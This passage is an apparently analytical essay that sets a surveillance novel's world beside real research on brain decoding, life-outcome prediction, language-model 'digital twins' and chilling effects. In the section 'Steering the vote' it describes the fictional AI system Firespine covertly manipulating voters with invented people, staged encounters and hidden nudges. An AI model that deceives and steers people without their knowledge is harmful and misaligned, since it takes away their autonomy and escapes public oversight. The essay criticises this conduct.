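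They did find a way to stop a device from broadcasting its user's thoughts by accident. One participant unlocked the decoder by silently saying a password, and the system correctly detected the password's presence or absence 98.75 per cent of the time. This would not protect a suspect, because whoever runs the machine could remove the lock. In the same study, a decoder trained only on attempts to speak aloud could also read inner speech at better than chance.

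Decoding is far more accurate when people are trying to speak. The survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) lists an implant that correctly decoded 97.5 per cent of attempted words from a vocabulary of 125,000. One participant in the inner-speech study, a man with ALS, now uses such an implant almost every day. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) notes that he can turn on a "privacy mode" when he does not want the researchers to record him.

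The best results in 2026 for decoding brain activity without surgery come from experiments on typing. Levy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity*, asked 35 healthy volunteers to memorise short sentences and type them while a machine recorded the magnetic fields of their brains. Their system got 29 per cent of the characters wrong on average, with 18 per cent wrong for the best participant and 47 per cent for the worst. With electrodes on the scalp instead, it got 65 per cent wrong on average.

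Private thought is harder to decode, partly because a decoder has to learn from examples that match known words to signals, and nobody can supply these for a spontaneous inner monologue. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) used silent reading as a substitute and decoded it at better than chance in one person.

### Reading a memory

All of these machines detect what someone is hearing, saying or thinking at that moment, whereas the Witness takes memories from a woman who is trying to withhold them. Two experiments from 2025 come closest to this, but both needed willing participants.

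In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) scanned six people while they watched short videos and trained a system to turn their brain activity into written descriptions. The participants then recalled videos the system had not trained on, each prompted by a verbal description. For the most successful participants, the text generated during recall identified the right video from 100 candidates nearly 40 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent by chance. Horikawa warned against treating the text as a literal reconstruction of what was in the mind, because the language model and the training captions also shape it.

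Ding, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Reading specific memories from human neurons before and after sleep*, recorded brain signals from ten epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients watched a 42-minute episode of the television series *24* and later described it from memory. The team trained a model to detect eight concepts, such as the main character and the White House. In the four seconds before a patient mentioned one of them, the model detected it more often than expected by chance, both on the same day and after a night's sleep. But the model had been trained on recordings made while the patient watched the episode, so to read Hunter's memories this way, the police would have needed electrodes in her brain when the events took place. The permanent implants proposed in the novel's bill would supply such recordings.

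### Rules for mental privacy

These experiments are far from what the novel describes, but that is no reason to delay making rules. Sankaran and Chiong propose judging each technology by whether the signals it decodes carry an intention to communicate. *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* (2026) explains that signals in the motor cortex mostly accompany a deliberate attempt to speak, whereas the brain regions that handle meaning are active whether or not a person wants to communicate. A device that decodes meaning is therefore the greater threat. The distinction is useful, although the counting experiment shows that signals in the motor cortex also reveal some things people have not chosen to say.

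A reply in the same journal, *Promises but Also Perils* (2026), adds that a good purpose does not determine how others will use a technology once it exists. The same argument about further uses appears in the novel's implant debate, but here it concerns devices that now help people speak.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and calls for explicit, informed consent to the use of a person's brain data. Hunter's interrogation would violate it. But the recommendation is not legally binding, so it could not by itself stop a government from legalizing such readings.

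## What data can tell about a person, and whether a watched person still chooses

### What everyday objects reveal

The Witness learns a great deal about people without interrogating them, and Hunter gives the washing machine as an example. Manufacturers first connected the machines to save water and electricity, then added sensors that report water quality to a central hub. She sees the benefit, because a fault at a water plant once gave her father blisters on his tongue. But the clothes in the drum also show whether their owner drinks too much, has eczema, takes drugs or is pregnant. A new model, with a sensor patterned on a pig's nose, can detect cancer early and refer the owner to a doctor. The result also goes to the local health trust, which markets its list of expected needs to insurers. The data are supposed to be anonymous, but Hunter thinks it is easy to tell whose they are.

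Neith wants to infer opinions as well as medical facts. While asking for one of Hunter's novels in Saul Shand's bookshop, she requests a year of his customer enquiries and decides to search other specialist dealers' records. She plans to profile the people who look for Hunter's work, then use "latent attribute inference", which estimates hidden characteristics from visible ones, to list everyone who shares their mindset. Anyone in the case who is also on the list may deserve a closer look.

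Shand then tells her that his records list a copy of *The Mad Cartographer's Garden*, but it is not in the shop. Whenever he traces the buyer of another Hunter title, the buyer has sold it on. One owner remembers an adventure about Saint Augustine, and the next describes a different book. This undermines the plan, because the list would have to include Neith and, if Shand is right, many people who have never read a page of the ghost books they ask for. Their enquiries show that they have heard a rumour, but reveal little about whether they agree with Hunter.

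Ghost books can have an innocent origin. Shand knows of a South American author who quarrelled with his publisher and burned his manuscript after the catalogues had gone to press, so dealers still list a book that nobody printed. Neith wonders whether Hunter instead tricked the world into believing in novels she never wrote. In either case, the catalogue entry looks the same as one for a real book.

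Even accurate records need interpretation. According to a passage in FoAM's reading notes, machine learning handles human irrationality poorly because the same thing can mean different things to two people, or to one person from moment to moment. Some protesters exploit this by wearing costumes that look harmless to people but the System flags as offensive. The interrogators make a similar mistake when they treat what Hunter calls her life as a list of dissidents, since a chart of her friendships might look exactly like a chart of a conspiracy.

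In his 2019 interview with Peper, Harkaway seemed to take both sides on how much data can tell about a person. He said that everyone has something to hide and "you just don't know what it is yet". It might be an undiagnosed illness, sympathy for trade unions, or a gaming habit from which an employer could infer something unwelcome about a person's impulses. He also said that memories are mostly wrong and people change them each time they go over them.

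These views are compatible, because a tumour is there whether or not the person knows about it, while the meaning of a friendship depends on the friends. If recall changes a memory, even a perfect reading captures only what Hunter remembers after days of questioning. Union sympathies are a harder case, because an employer who infers them is doing much the same thing as Neith does with the book enquiries, and Harkaway evidently thinks such guesses can be right.

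### Predicting a life

The government in Annie Bekele's video game takes this kind of inference further. It calculates what citizens will do, might do and would do if circumstances allowed, and it can adjust potential rebels before they break any rules. Real attempts to predict people's lives have been much less successful. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports on the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that used a study that had followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000.

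The organisers provided about 13,000 variables on some 4,000 families, covering the child's first nine years. The data came from interviews with parents, children and teachers, and from tests and observations in the home. The 160 competing teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, eviction from the family home and a parent's loss of a job. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had held back.

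They used R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. Slides from NICHD (2024), the US government's child health institute, give the best scores as 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and no more than 0.06 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well. Matthew Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin, who interviewed him for the *Harvard Data Science Review*, that he doubted a 13,001st variable would make a huge difference. The teams used widely varying methods but mostly failed on the same children.

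Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. A girl they call Bella had a happy early childhood, but her father died unexpectedly after the last measurements and her mother became depressed. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for a boy called Charles, who got 1.75. He had spent that term taking online lessons in the basement, where he often played video games, and his grades recovered once his mother made him work upstairs. Another child, Lola, did better than predicted. An elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning when she was small and her home life was risky.

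Lundberg and colleagues divide a model's error into two parts. Irreducible error arises because people with identical data can have different outcomes. Learning error arises because the model misjudges the average outcome for people with those data. Recording more about each person reduces the first but can increase the second, because the number of possible combinations of answers grows much faster than the number of people to learn from. Even if all 12,942 variables in their study were yes-or-no questions, there would be more combinations than people who have ever lived.

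Unlike the contestants, the Witness could have recorded the neighbour and the basement, and it has a whole country to learn from. Lundberg and colleagues think prediction may also work better over very short periods, such as a day. The Witness might therefore be good at predicting who will miss work tomorrow. But adjusting a citizen now to prevent a rebellion years later would require the kind of forecast that failed for Bella.

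### Simulating a person

The contest predates today's language models, which researchers now use to build "digital twins" meant to answer questions as a particular person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins of people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They then compared the twins' answers with the people's in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' answers scored 0.748 for accuracy. A model given only basic facts such as age, education and political party scored 0.746, one given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged only 0.20.

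In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reanalysed these results along with three other datasets. They separated each answer into the average response to the question and the individual's difference from that average. In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the AI model.

They then asked how much of each person's departure from the average was predictable at all. In one dataset, about 2,000 people had answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. Only about 61 per cent of the variation in their departures was stable, so Harkaway has a point about meanings that shift. Most of the stable part was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but coriander less. From hundreds of a person's answers to other questions, the AI model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific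 part. The person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent, so the model had missed much that could be known about them.

Political opinions were easier to predict. On ten questions about support for particular policies, the model recovered about a quarter of the stable, question-specific variation, compared with less than 1 per cent on 29 other questions. Neith may therefore be better able to identify Hunter's political sympathisers than to predict anything else about them, but she would need better evidence than enquiries about unobtainable books.

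Other studies report better predictions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes twins built from interviews that predicted people's survey answers 83 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced them themselves two weeks later. Twins built from demographic facts alone managed 74 per cent. Some of that success probably comes from predicting what most people say, as Ahn and colleagues found elsewhere. In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, models that read essays by Britons born in 1958 predicted their cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. Ahn and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Stronger models released since then may do better, but they will still struggle to predict answers that people change from one month to the next.

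These results should only partly reassure Hunter. A government that wants to win a vote only needs to shift the total, and it can do that without understanding any single voter. The models in Ahn and colleagues' study were much better at the group level. Across 133 questions, their average answers correlated at 0.77 with the human averages.

### Steering the vote

The System already words each question differently for each voter, which gives it one way to shift the vote total. If a panel were deciding whether to fund an expensive drug, the software could emphasise the patients to a nurse and the budget to an accountant. Both might understand the issue better, but each might have voted differently after reading the other's version. Since they form their opinions in private, neither would notice.

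Oliver Smith's trust does something similar with London's commuters. His staff study how people choose their route to work, then offer them information they "haven't yet realised they want". Many people take the same route every day out of habit, so he concentrates on the ones he calls "floating voters". Smith can fairly say that commuters still choose where they are going, and they find out when they arrive whether his advice was good.

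The Fire Judges use Firespine to apply such methods to voting, steering it toward a chosen result. Firespine encourages people to vote when they are likely to be wise and discourages them when they are not. It invents people to start useful discussions and creates movements to oppose harmful ones. It also arranges chance meetings and other small experiences that change enough voters' minds to alter the outcome. Neith has switched on a "serendipity" setting that apparently arranges pleasant accidents for her, and she tells Smith she enjoys it, but Firespine arranges such accidents for people who never asked for them.

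The Fire Judges, who call themselves "secret civil servants", defend this on the grounds that voters are irrational. The founders of earlier democracies assumed voters were rational, but the System's designers did not. They relied instead on what they call a Smart Crowd, a group of sober people who study a question separately and whose combined answer is usually excellent. But demagogues can stampede such a crowd, bad information can mislead it, and fear can turn it into a mob. Under the System, that mob would control the most powerful surveillance machine ever built. In the Judges' account, Firespine therefore nudges people towards the vote they would have cast as their better selves.

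Harkaway told Peper that people are building AI because they want "a perfect, wise friend" who will stop them doing stupid things, and he compared this friend to the angels they were promised, who never turn up. People usually know when a friend is advising them and can ignore the advice, but they can't refuse Firespine's advice because nobody knows it has been given.

The danger the Judges describe is real, and many democracies limit what a majority can do. Courts can strike down popular laws, and some constitutions require more than a simple majority for major changes. These restraints are public, so voters can argue about them and sometimes remove them. The Judges could have proposed a public version of Firespine, with published rules and a record of every intervention. They did not, presumably because a nudge works less well on people who can see it.

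Firespine also damages the collective wisdom it is supposed to protect. A large group can be wiser than its members because their separate mistakes tend to cancel out. If a machine pushes many of them in the same direction, its mistakes do not cancel out, and the group's decisions become only as good as the machine's. The Judges have no independent way to check those decisions either, because they define a foolish vote as one the voter's better self would not have cast, and they decide what that better self wants.

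Neith replies that "our mistakes must be our own", because otherwise people cannot become more than they are. A vote that Firespine has corrected no longer expresses the voters' choice, even if the result is better for them, and they lose the chance to learn from a bad decision. The Witness makes a similar point when Neith tells it about Firespine. It has heard that consciousness may come from an entity's ability to observe itself. It suggests, and Neith agrees, that the public has given up that ability and become less alive.

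Families, newspapers and advertisers influence everybody, so no vote is entirely the voter's own, as a defender of Firespine could point out. But people can argue with a newspaper or buy a different one. Neith cannot even tell the public what she has found, because news reaches people through the same machine. Her decision to side with Hunter may not be entirely her own either.

### How people behave under observation

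Surveillance might change people's choices even if nobody tampered with the vote. Harkaway told Peper that surveillance is "first and always about control", and that it can make people more cautious or more rash. He had in mind the Panopticon, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Bentham called it a mill for grinding rogues honest. Harkaway thought Bentham was half right, because the pressure can force people to comply but also creates "explosive resistance".

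openDemocracy's *The AI Panopticon* quotes Shabana Mahmood, as UK Home Secretary, saying that her ultimate vision was to use AI to achieve "what Jeremy Bentham tried to do with his panopticon". In the novel, Bekele thinks Bentham misunderstood how such a place would work. He remembers the watchers at Haile Selassie's court becoming paranoid about missing something, while the people they watched began to flaunt their sins.

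To show how far the pressure can go, Harkaway said that about a third of East Germans had spied on the rest for the Stasi, the secret police, and that many were horrified to learn from the files that they had done so, because they did not remember it. His figure is far too high. In *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS*, the Bundesarchiv, the German federal archive that holds the files, puts the number of unofficial collaborators in 1989 at about 189,000, or one for every 90 citizens. A historian cited in DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) counted 620,000 over the state's whole existence, including some West Germans. That is still less than 4 per cent of a population of 16 million.

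The archive also casts some doubt on the idea that collaborators forgot they had collaborated. They gave a written or spoken commitment, and their motives included political conviction, fear and the hope of a better career. Some may have repressed the memory later, but Harkaway offers no evidence that this was common. The true figure for collaborators suggests that a government can watch a country closely with the help of a small minority.

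His evidence for revolt is also thin. He mentions a fruit-seller who set himself on fire in a marketplace, presumably Mohamed Bouazizi, whose death in 2011 helped start the Arab Spring. Bouazizi was protesting after officials confiscated his goods, and surveillance was at most part of the background.

There is better evidence that surveillance makes people cautious. In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney argue that AI surveillance will "suffocate the very foundations of healthy democratic societies". They call for bans on facial recognition and stronger limits on how long anyone may keep personal data. Their essay is an argument rather than a study, but Penney had already measured such an effect. In a study published in 2016, he compared visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after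 June 2013, when the press revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. Visits had been rising, but they dropped immediately after the revelations and then kept falling. Penney could not ask readers why they stayed away, but the timing fits a fear of being watched.

Those readers were avoiding lawful information on a subject of public importance. The System depends on voters who study each question before they decide, and the Witness can see everything they look up. A citizen who wanted to read the case against the implant bill might decide it was safer not to, and the panel would then be less well informed even if the Fire Judges did not interfere.
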